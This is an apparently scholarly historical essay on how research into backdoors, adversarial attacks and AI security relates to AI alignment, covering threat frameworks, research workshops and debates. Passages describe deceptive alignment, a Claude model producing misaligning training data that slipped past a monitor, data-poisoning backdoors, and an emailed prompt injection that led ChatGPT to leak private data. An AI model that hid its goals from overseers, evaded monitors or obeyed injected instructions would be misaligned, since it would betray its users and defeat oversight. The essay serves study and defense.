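In June 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, explained why a model that had learned the wrong goal might hide it, even without an attacker. If the model understood that it was in training and expected training to end, it would have a reason to behave as its designers wished until then, because otherwise they would change it. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. Like a BadNet, such a model would pass ordinary tests and misbehave later. Its trigger would be some sign that people could no longer correct it.

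*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and two others, also grouped deliberately planted backdoors with dangerous abilities that emerge unplanned, as hidden functionality that operators need to detect. Hendrycks helped organize the detection contest the following year.

Comparing backdoors to hidden goals is most useful for testing detectors. Researchers who plant a backdoor know it is there, so they can count how often a detector finds it. This at least partly answers the objection that worries about deceptive AI are untestable.

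An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants a trigger that is small, reliable and rare in ordinary data, and Neural Cleanse takes advantage of the small size. Nobody chooses the trigger for a goal learned by accident, so it need not have these properties. A condition such as "nobody is able to shut this system down" cannot be written as a patch of pixels, so a search over masks and colors would never find it. The behavior may also be harder to recognize, because a system pursuing a goal might do something different in each situation, while a BadNet gives one wrong label.

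No one has 1,000 correctly labeled networks with accidental hidden goals on which to train a detector. If a detector finds nothing, developers can't tell whether the network has no hidden goal or the detector missed one. Kaneko's result doesn't solve this problem, because it requires labeled examples of the conditions that trigger the behavior. For a deceptive system, developers might get those examples only after it had done harm.

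In one respect, an accidental goal might be easier to find than a planted one. The contestants tried to evade detectors, and Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker chose special random numbers. Ordinary training does neither, so a goal that arose from it might leave clearer traces in the weights. This advantage could disappear if developers kept retraining a model until a detector stopped flagging it, because they would be selecting for models that evade the detector.

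Reese and colleagues reported "natural" trojans, which arise when a network learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts as if someone had planted them. Nobody planted them, but they are closer to the useful hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied than to a goal.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a language model with a trigger that nobody chose. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but when the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding data, it gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. This is closer to an accidental hidden goal than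 a BadNet is, but the researchers knew where to look because they had supplied the harmful data themselves. Learning a trigger from data also doesn't imply that the model was planning to deceive anyone.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless

A person who looks through Gu and colleagues' training images can see stop signs labeled as speed limits. Developers of language models also screen their training data for objectionable content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a screen at Anthropic. The team, which included Hubinger, instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and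 role-play.

The test deliberately favored the attacker. A real attacker might have no access to the monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defenses. The test shows what an adaptive search can get past a screen, but not how often such data would occur by chance. In this case, an AI system following instructions wrote the data.

Screening can also fail when the harmful effect depends on a combination of datasets. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor when combined with similar clean data. They demonstrated this with a digit classifier much like the one in the BadNets experiments. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". The other digits in the training set had no patch and correct labels. When other digits had the patch, the trained network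 called them "7" only 9.8% of the time. The figure rose to 60.5% after Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data.

In the original data, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the false label, so the network could learn that these shapes mean "7" and pay little attention to the patch. The correctly labeled digits made shape alone unreliable, so the patch became the best way to predict the false labels. Clean examples also helped language models learn a trigger. One model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues mixed in 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, a particular name, and never otherwise.

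A developer who tested each dataset separately, even by training a trial model on it, could therefore approve both and still end up with a backdoor. Developers combine data from many sources, so this could conceivably happen without an attacker. One experiment came close to such a case by combining examples of reward hacking with an instruction that asks for the bad behavior during training. This technique is supposed to keep the behavior from appearing elsewhere, but here the instruction acted as the trigger. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the instruction was present and left it about the same under a normal instruction.

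## Adversarial machine learning becomes a branch of cybersecurity

IARPA's program on backdoors was one of several official efforts to protect machine learning from attackers. In the same month, February 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). GARD supported developing defenses against adversarial attacks on AI systems, according to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Standards bodies, a vulnerability center and large companies followed within two years, bringing practices from computer security such as common terms, public advisories and records of past attacks.

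### A vocabulary and an advisory

On October 30, 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They had reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the research and sorted its terms into attacks, defenses and consequences. The taxonomy classifies attacks by target, technique, and the attacker's knowledge of the model. For instance, it lists the fast gradient sign method as a single-step technique under gradient-based evasion. It lists consequences separately because an attack's outcome also depends on the defense and may differ from what the attacker intended.

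Tabassi and colleagues defined the subject by motive, as attacks by adversaries with "malevolent intentions". They placed harm from unintentional causes "such as design flaws or data biases" outside the scope of security. This excludes most of what Amodei and colleagues had called accidents. For example, a badly written reward is a design flaw even when an agent exploits it.

Staff at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had a different reason for thinking the draft was too narrow. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague noted that the draft summarized academic papers, mostly about classifiers, in the academics' own terms. They urged NIST to take a broader view because the taxonomy would shape policy.

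The same institute houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes advisories about security flaws. An advisory normally names the affected product, rates the danger and explains the fix. On March 19, 2020, CERT/CC issued one that fit this format poorly, because it covered all neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. CERT/CC called the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and notified no vendor, since no single product was at fault. The severity score was 0 only because the fields used to calculate it were blank. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary layers of protection around the model and adversarial training, though it warned that this training guarantees nothing. It also rejected defenses that merely hide the gradient, and listed a month-old paper on adaptive attacks by Tramèr and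 colleagues among its references.

The CERT/CC advisory goes too far when it says that such classifiers "can always be fooled". That claim is easy to justify if the attacker may submit any input, but the advisory's formal definition requires the attacker to obtain any other label by changing an input by less than an arbitrary ε. Known attacks cannot do this to every image if the classifier has had adversarial training.

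### How the Threat Matrix works

Security analysts already had a standard way of describing intruders. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains a catalog called ATT&CK, first released in 2015. In an October 2020 survey cited in Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, more than 80% of companies used it. ATT&CK is a table in which each column is a tactic, something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a network or staying there. The entries in each column are techniques for achieving it.

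On October 22, 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organizations, released the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a table modeled on ATT&CK. Nicolas Papernot, who had written with Goodfellow on why defense is hard, was among the contributors. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explained that the table copied ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. It also stated the premise: "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec problem."

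The contributors changed the meaning of "persistence" from staying inside a company's network, as in ATT&CK, to staying inside the machine learning part of it. They also colored techniques specific to machine learning orange and those taken from ATT&CK white, because they had found that real attackers use either kind or both. In one exercise, Microsoft's own testers used a valid account to find a model's file and training data (white), searched offline for adversarial examples (orange), and then sent these to the live service.

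One technique can serve several tactics. In the current version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), fooling a model counts as defense evasion when researchers disguise malware traffic, as initial access when fraudsters pass a tax office's face check, and as impact when altered text makes a translation service produce vulgar output. The tactic records the attacker's purpose, which the formulas for worst-case error leave out.

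The first release had stated limits. It listed only known techniques, recommended no firm defenses and did not rank the risks.

### One attack, step by step

Proofpoint sells software that filters email. In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at the security company Silent Break Security, worked out how to get better scores from its spam model. MITRE divides what they did into five steps:

| Step | Tactic | What the researchers did |
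|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discovery | Noticed that Proofpoint left its model's scores in the headers of emails |
| 2 | AI model access | Sent many emails through the system and collected the scores |
| 3 | AI attack staging | Trained a neural network on the emails and scores, as a copy of the model |
| 4 | AI attack staging | Searched the copy for words that raised or lowered the score |
| 5 | Impact | Wrote malicious emails that the real system scored favorably |

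Words such as "calculation" and "asset" improved the score, while "software" and "unsub" worsened it. The first two steps were ordinary snooping, which supplied the data needed to train a substitute model. The last three were a standard black-box attack using that model.

An entry on the attack appeared in the US vulnerability database on March 30, 2020. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The researchers had copied an intermediate score that the product did not use directly to block spam and did not use at all to detect viruses. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers ran a second detection engine that adapted to each recipient.

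Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. Still, MITRE's account gives no success rate and does not mention any harmful email reaching a customer, so it shows that the researchers could influence a score but little about how dangerous this was. Proofpoint advised customers to reject messages to nonexistent addresses, because the automatic replies carried the scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, and neither measure changed the model.

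### How much attacking there was

Microsoft reported "a notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over the previous four years but gave no figures. It did quote a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks *on AI systems* would use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The matrix's introduction applied the 30% to cyberattacks in general, a far larger claim. Eidson repeated the larger claim in MITRE's article *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*.

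There was better evidence about readiness from a survey of 28 organizations, ranging from small businesses to Fortune 500 companies and governments, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. Security analysts tended to regard the risk as futuristic. Microsoft called this "cognitive dissonance", but the analysts may have been judging correctly from the attacks they had seen. The sample was too small to give a precise estimate for industry as a whole, and an organization that lacked tools had not necessarily been attacked.

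The records of attacks give the analysts some support. The *Case Studies Page* that accompanied the matrix called for attacks on commercial systems in use, which ruled out the toy problems that Gilmer and colleagues had complained about. MITRE now labels each case as an incident or an exercise, and five of the seven from the first release are exercises. In one of the two incidents, an outside researcher got into the source code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, because a server let anyone register an account. The matrix's contributors noted that this involved no adversarial machine learning. The other incident was the first release's only case of hostile people corrupting a learning system. In 2016, Twitter users fed abusive language to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations there, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. Microsoft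 withdrew it within 24 hours.

In spring 2021 Microsoft, MITRE and a larger group of partners released a second version and renamed it ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). By July 2026 it had nearly 70 cases, including eleven that MITRE had added since the start of June, ten of them staged by researchers. But some techniques that began as exercises are now used on a large scale. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. The third step of the Proofpoint attack used the same technique with far less data. ATLAS also lists as an incident the phishing pages with altered logos that Apruzzese and colleagues found. The pages fooled the model that checks logos, but other parts of the detector caught them.

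The share of exercises is weak evidence of how often real attacks happen, because researchers publish their successes, while companies rarely disclose attacks and some may not notice them.

### The adversary that the security form leaves out

The security profession kept much of what machine learning researchers had developed. In an ATLAS entry from July 2026, MITRE tells red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf, to define the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge and resources, which is a threat model in Goodfellow's sense. MITRE also tells them to examine the whole system, including the software around the model and the people who use it. Raji and Dobbe had criticized AI safety research for neglecting those things.

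A red team resembles the imagined tester in robustness research, but one that uses ATLAS imitates realistic attackers and ranks their possible moves by likelihood and harm. It may therefore reasonably skip a rare failure that no realistic attacker would look for.

In this arrangement, the trained system itself is never the adversary. ATLAS has 16 tactics, and MITRE describes each as something "the adversary" is doing or trying to do, with the AI system as the target or the route. The rules for case studies have the same effect, because a case must involve harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional concerns of computer security. The boat in CoastRunners that circled for points would not qualify, because the system was working as built and nobody had stolen its data, tampered with it or shut it down.

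AI agents that can read email and operate other software make the boundary less clear. In a 2025 demonstration recorded in ATLAS, the security company Radware hid instructions in an email. When the user asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions, collected private information and sent it out. The AI system acted against its user, though on an outsider's orders. MITRE recommends running such agents in isolated environments, limiting their network access, and using separate software to check their inputs and outputs. The same measures would restrict an agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training, but recovery would be harder. After an attack like Radware's, a security team can delete the email and anything the agent stored because of it. A goal learned in training is spread through the weights, and retraining may fail to remove it, as Gu and colleagues found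 with their street-sign backdoor.

### Bugs, biases and the 2022 workshop

In July 2022 two university centers, at Georgetown and Stanford, brought together security staff, researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss whether the procedures for software flaws would work for AI. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They identified four ways in which AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs:

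- The flaw comes from the interaction of the training data with the training algorithm, so developers have trouble predicting it before they train the model.
- Fixing it may require expensive retraining, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, or may be impossible.
- It may exist only briefly, in a model that its owner updates constantly, or only in some customized copies.
- People may disagree about whether it is a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses near a face recognition camera could be an attacker or just a person in the sun.

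The second difference changes what a security department does. If no patch exists, a company is more likely to keep running a system with known flaws and try to limit the damage.

The last difference has legal consequences. The main US law against hacking depends heavily on unauthorized access, and many attacks on AI don't require it, because the attacker submits an input like any other user. Musser and colleagues nevertheless advised against a new law on "AI hacking", because it could easily be too broad and other laws probably already forbid malicious attacks.

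Several participants thought that AI flaws were in some respects closer to algorithmic bias than to software bugs. Both AI flaws and bias come from data and design choices, and developers cannot fix them by correcting one line of code. Fairness researchers had studied how such choices cause harm in practice, and Musser and colleagues recommended that security researchers consult them. The comparison also weakens the boundary in NIST's 2019 draft, which had put data biases outside security because they are unintentional, since an attacker can deliberately exploit a fault that nobody intended.

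The workshop still concluded that the differences were too small to justify separate procedures, and that companies should extend the existing ones. The people who reached this view were not neutral, since four of the report's 17 authors had contributed to the Threat Matrix and a fifth, Jonathan Spring, had helped write the CERT/CC advisory. That advisory had no severity score and no vendor, which is a reason to doubt that the old forms suit the new flaws. The Proofpoint case, however, went through the usual channels without much trouble, because there was a particular product, a company to respond and a setting to change. Existing procedures seem to work when a flaw can be fixed outside the model, but to offer little when the model itself would have to change.

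Musser and colleagues also criticized adversarial machine learning research. By some counts, it made up less than 1% of academic work on AI, and much of it assumed implausible attackers. They wanted researchers to work more closely with security staff so that their studies would address more likely threats.

### Where officials draw the line now

NIST withdrew its 2019 draft in March 2023 and published the final version of a replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in January 2024. It classifies attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's 2025 edition separates attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, from attacks on generative AI, such as chatbots. The subject now covers much more than altered images, but it still concerns deliberate attacks.

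NIST deals with accidents in a different document, its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. According to Qi and colleagues, NIST uses the framework to advise people working on safety to learn from fields such as transportation and health care, and to refer those working on security to its cybersecurity guidance. Funding has been divided in a similar way. The US National Science Foundation's program on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, which was the purpose of GARD.

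Qi and colleagues defined safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They found this consistent with the definitions Britain's AI Safety Institute used at the time. The two are linked, because an attacker who breaks a system's safeguards may cause it to harm others. But safety engineers usually estimate failure rates from past data, while security engineers plan for the worst case.

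This division splits Yudkowsky's argument in two. Qi and colleagues list "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety because an AI system that pursues a harmful goal of its own endangers the world around it. But under their scheme, the worst-case reasoning that Yudkowsky wanted designers to apply to such a system belongs to security. Qi and colleagues did not want a strict division. They observed that safety researchers were paying more attention to adversaries, particularly in work on existential risks, and warned that policymakers who read "safety" narrowly might leave security out of their rules.

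In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, citing the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This meaning of "security" is broader than the one in ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy, because it covers harm people do with a working AI system as well as attacks on the system. Amodei and colleagues had called such misuse "abuse" in 2016 and listed it separately from security.

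## Workshops on safety and workshops on security, 2016 to 2022

Officials had put attacks and accidents in separate documents. Researchers who organized workshops, which are short meetings attached to large conferences, also had to decide whether to cover the two together. Organizers list the topics they want in a call for papers, invite speakers, and choose short papers from the submissions. Eleven workshops from 2016 to 2022 show which problems organizers thought belonged together, and who moved between safety and security.

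### One workshop becomes two

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild took place in New York in June 2016, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who had also worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", organized it with Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Adrian Weller, and two MIRI researchers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. In his call for papers, *CfP* (2016), Steinhardt treated unfamiliar and hostile inputs as parts of the same problem, asking how anyone can trust a system to keep working "in the presence of novel and potentially adversarial input distributions".

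The workshop ran again that December in Barcelona, at NIPS (now NeurIPS). Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud joined the organizers, and Dietterich and the MIRI researchers left. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) added value learning, the problem of getting a system to learn what its users care about. NeurIPS's abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, covers the other topics but omits value learning. Goodfellow gave an invited talk, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016). One sponsor was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers and says that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

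A year later, the same people ran two workshops. On Friday, December 8, 2017, Steinhardt and Liang held one on security with Nicolas Papernot, Dawn Song, Bo Li and Chang Liu. On Saturday, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Duvenaud held one on alignment with David Krueger and Anca Dragan. Krakovna described the alignment workshop as a longer-term version of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild.

Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues complained in *Machine Learning and Computer Security* that machine learning lacked the well-defined attack models and proofs of ordinary computer security. Their *Call for Papers* for the Machine Learning and Security workshop asked authors to explain how their work related to security, for instance by describing an attack model. It invited papers on poisoned data, stolen models and malicious web addresses, but also on present or future misuse. Steinhardt chaired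 a session on society that included a talk by Allan Dafoe on international security and the BadNets paper on backdoors, which the workshop named the best paper on attacks.

On Saturday the opponent was the AI system itself. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues began with misaligned incentives, which they called common among people and expected to see in machines. They mentioned "adversarial data" only as one of several obstacles to reliability. One speaker, Gillian Hadfield, compared reward functions to contracts. Nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover, and each party has reasons to exploit the gaps. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about flawed specifications, but it comes from economics and doesn't involve a burglar or hacker. Krakovna thought rewards might be harder to write than contracts, because people who sign a contract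 share some common sense that AI agents lacked.

### Goodfellow's two talks

Goodfellow spoke on both days and reused many of his slides. In both talks he traced adversarial examples back to a 2004 paper on fooling spam filters, then presented thermometer encoding and ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network partly on attacks made for other networks. He gave different reasons in each talk for wanting these defenses.

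In Friday's talk, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017), the attacker was an outsider working through a substitute model. The slides do not mention alignment. Goodfellow listed two drawbacks of thermometer encoding: it slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images and gave only a small gain against substitute-model attacks. Saturday's slides do not list these drawbacks, although he told the alignment researchers there was "a long road ahead".

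On Saturday the attacker was an agent maximizing a learned reward. Goodfellow also doubted that alignment was the best way to make AI safe, because people disagree about values, some have bad ones, and people can cooperate without being fully aligned. He thought simpler principles, such as having little impact or taking only reversible actions, were more likely to succeed than modeling human preferences.

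He also considered an easier goal, a system that produces only the kinds of thing people have liked before. Image generators are already meant to do this. One added floating symbols to its pictures of cats, presumably because so many cat pictures have captions. Goodfellow called another generator's images an improvement on adversarial examples but "still not a satisfying safety mechanism".

Four of his five talks in this sample were at workshops on safety, reliability or alignment. The organizers evidently thought their audiences should hear about attacks on image classifiers. The invitations are weaker evidence of what security researchers thought of alignment.

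### Attack papers at safety workshops

Steinhardt also helped Papernot and three others organize a security workshop in Montreal in December 2018. Judging by their titles (NeurIPS, 2018), none of the 27 new papers was about rewards or human values. One, the DeepMind paper on finding rare failures in simulated cars and humanoids, was about accidents.

SafeAI, a workshop series at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, had a broader program. In its 2019 call, it asked how to make systems "more ethically aligned" and how to assess their risks and vulnerabilities. According to CSER's *SafeAI 2019*, the meeting had sessions on automated driving, adversarial machine learning, and the safety of artificial general intelligence. An IBM team won the best paper award for a way to detect backdoors.

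The clearest mismatch between a call for papers and the papers it attracted came at ICLR in May 2019. Krakovna and others organized a workshop there called SafeML, partly to bring together researchers who worked on near-term and long-term safety. The call, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, invited people from several fields, including security, and described eleven topics without mentioning an attacker. Yet Krakovna (2019) reported in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that 14 of the 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples and only 5 were about long-term safety or alignment. She explained that the selection reflected what people had submitted.

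In one of the five papers, Krueger and colleagues described a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make this easier by waking the owner early. No outsider is involved, and the robot's predictions would be accurate.

Participants in the panel discussions agreed that work on adversarial robustness could help with alignment, much as Goodfellow had argued in 2017. But they cautioned that a fix for a present-day problem might not be general enough to transfer, even to a problem that looks similar. Robustness research gives this warning some support, since a digit classifier trained to resist small changes had failed when the backgrounds were altered.

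### The workshops of 2021 and 2022

In May 2021 Chen, Xie and colleagues, in *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, announced "the first attempts towards bridging the gap of these two communities". Steinhardt had invited researchers in security and value learning to a single workshop almost five years earlier. Chen and colleagues may have meant a different gap, because their example of safety was a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (ICLR, 2021) starts with attacks and ends with "Futuristic concerns about AI safety". Only about four of the 50 papers on the program have titles about safe or ethical behavior by agents, and the rest have titles about attacks, defenses or other technical subjects.

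That July, Su, Dong and colleagues brought together Carlini, Mądry and others at the ICML workshop *A Blessing in Disguise* to discuss adversarial machine learning. The organizers wanted researchers to prevent attacks, but they also promoted beneficial uses of adversarial methods, such as protecting privacy and testing systems for safety. In 2022, ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* went further, describing these methods as a way to improve "trustworthiness", including robustness, explainability and fairness. Neither workshop mentioned alignment in its stated scope.

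In December 2022 Hendrycks, Krakovna, Song, Steinhardt and Carlini combined all of these subjects in one workshop at NeurIPS. In *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, they listed four categories from a research agenda of the previous year: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which includes defense against cyberattacks. The organizers wrote in the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), that to their knowledge it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to explicitly discuss existential risks.

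The program listed about 130 posters. Roughly 40 of the titles mention adversaries, attacks, poisoning or backdoors, and about 16 mention alignment, rewards or side effects. The team that attacked KataGo presented its work there, as did researchers who had found ways to make language models ignore their instructions.

The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk. The 2017 security workshop's prize had been $1,000. Authors who connected an attack on a classifier to human extinction may therefore have been explaining why they did the work, or may only have wanted the prize.

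### What the organizers asked for

The table compares the workshops' calls for papers, or their stated aims where those give more detail. "Attackers" covers any mention of hostile people or inputs. "Accidents" covers failures that need no attacker, and "alignment" covers human values and faulty objectives. "In passing" marks a topic that the organizers mentioned in a word or phrase but did not develop. A few entries could be classified differently.

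| Workshop | Attackers | Accidents | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML, June 2016 | Yes | Yes | In passing |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS, December 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine Learning and Computer Security, NIPS, December 2017 | Yes | Only as bugs | No |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS, December 2017 | In passing | Yes | Yes |
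| Security in Machine Learning, NeurIPS, December 2018 | Yes | Only as bugs | No |
| SafeAI, AAAI, January 2019 | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| SafeML, ICLR, May 2019 | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR, May 2021 | Yes | Yes | In passing |
| A Blessing in Disguise, ICML, July 2021 | Yes | In passing | No |
| New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, ICML, July 2022 | Yes | In passing | No |
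| Machine Learning Safety, NeurIPS, December 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five groups of organizers who clearly asked for work on alignment also referred to attacks, security or vulnerabilities, but the organizers of the four workshops devoted to security or adversarial methods did not ask for work on alignment.

### People, vocabulary and problems

Some organizers were involved in both safety and security workshops. Steinhardt helped run six of the eleven workshops, including both from December 2017. Song and Bo Li each helped run three, and Li also gave an invited talk at the 2022 safety workshop. Carlini helped organize the 2022 safety workshop after serving on the program committees of the security workshops in 2017 and 2018. The page for the 2019 SafeML workshop lists Carlini, Goodfellow and Athalye, apparently as reviewers, alongside alignment researchers such as Christiano and Leike.

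Krakovna had followed research on attacks since at least May 2017. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017), she judged that defenses were still behind attacks but "starting to catch up", partly because of new methods for detecting adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner broke several such detectors that year.

Some safety and security workshops also shared a sponsor. Open Philanthropy supported the reliability workshop of December 2016, the security workshop of 2018 and the ICLR workshop of 2021. It recommended only $3,000 for the 2021 event, but Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations* records the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A funder concerned about alignment thus had a reason to support work on attacks, whether or not the people presenting that work shared its concern.

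These overlaps involve only a few organizers, reviewers and funders, and other security researchers may have paid little attention to the safety workshops. In 2023 the organizers of BANDS, a workshop on backdoors, listed eight events under *Related Workshops*. The list included the 2017 security workshop and the 2021 ICLR workshop. It omitted Aligned AI, SafeML and the 2022 safety workshop, although the announcement for the 2022 safety workshop had named backdoors as a topic. One list is slight evidence, and the organizers may simply have chosen events with similar titles.

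The workshops differed more sharply in vocabulary. Security organizers wrote about attack models and threat models, while alignment organizers wrote about values, incentives and preferences. Goodfellow could switch vocabularies from one day to the next and use the same slides on defenses.

Both kinds of workshop accepted papers on adversarial examples and backdoors, but problems with a system's objective, such as the coffee robot's, appeared almost entirely at workshops on safety or alignment. Judging by the calls for papers and the paper titles, the idea that a trained system might be its designers' adversary did not come up at any pure security workshop in the sample.

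Titles and calls for papers are a limited guide to what researchers believed. SafeML had more papers on adversarial examples than its call suggested. Researchers also submit work wherever the deadline and conference suit them. In 2022 Adam Gleave, who helped attack KataGo, had papers at both the ICML adversarial workshop and the NeurIPS safety workshop. The sample also understates the amount of security activity, since it omits six of the eight events on the backdoor organizers' list.

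### A conference for secure and trustworthy machine learning

In February 2023 the engineering society IEEE held its first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in Raleigh, North Carolina, giving researchers who worked on attacks and defenses their own conference. Papernot, one of its founders, had chaired the 2018 workshop that aimed at "charting a path towards secure and trustworthy ML", and the conference used the same two adjectives in its name. The workshop had published no proceedings, so its authors had to publish formally elsewhere, and SaTML gave them a specialized place to do so.

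"Trustworthy" could cover fairness and explainability as well as robustness, as it did at the 2022 ICML workshop. Like "safety", the term covers more than deliberate attacks, but using it does not raise arguments about powerful AI systems with goals of their own.

The first conference also included critics of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues presented their paper on real attackers there on February 8. They wrote that it began at a seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022, where participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The team then searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. Of the 88 research papers they reviewed, only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the attacker's time.

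## The objection that worst-case alignment scenarios cannot be tested

Apruzzese and colleagues could search a database of incidents for real attacks, and it was informative that they found none. Nobody could run a similar search for AI systems that outwit their designers, because no such system had been built. Several well-known researchers concluded that the worst alignment scenarios were speculation, and in 2016 and 2019 they argued about this in public with people who disagreed.

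### A poll of AI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wanted to check the alarm over Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against expert opinion. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 of its fellows on his behalf and asked only when they thought people would achieve it. Going by the percentages in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

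Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticized Etzioni's survey of AI experts in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). The survey had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself had answered that it was "more than 25 years" away, and Etzioni's reasoning therefore counted him as unworried. The same replies could have supported the headline that 75% of experts consider superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly.

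Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, since a date is not a probability of harm. They also argued that Bostrom's case did not depend on a date. The danger they described was deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimization process more intelligent than the people who wrote its objectives. They compared Etzioni to someone who tells nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because cheap electricity is a benefit. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This single case, picked because the expert was wrong, shows only that a leading expert can misjudge what is feasible.

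Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained his main point that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, although the data he had offered were opinions about timing.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection favored those that did, and AI systems have no such history. LeCun and Zador also thought that seeking dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies.

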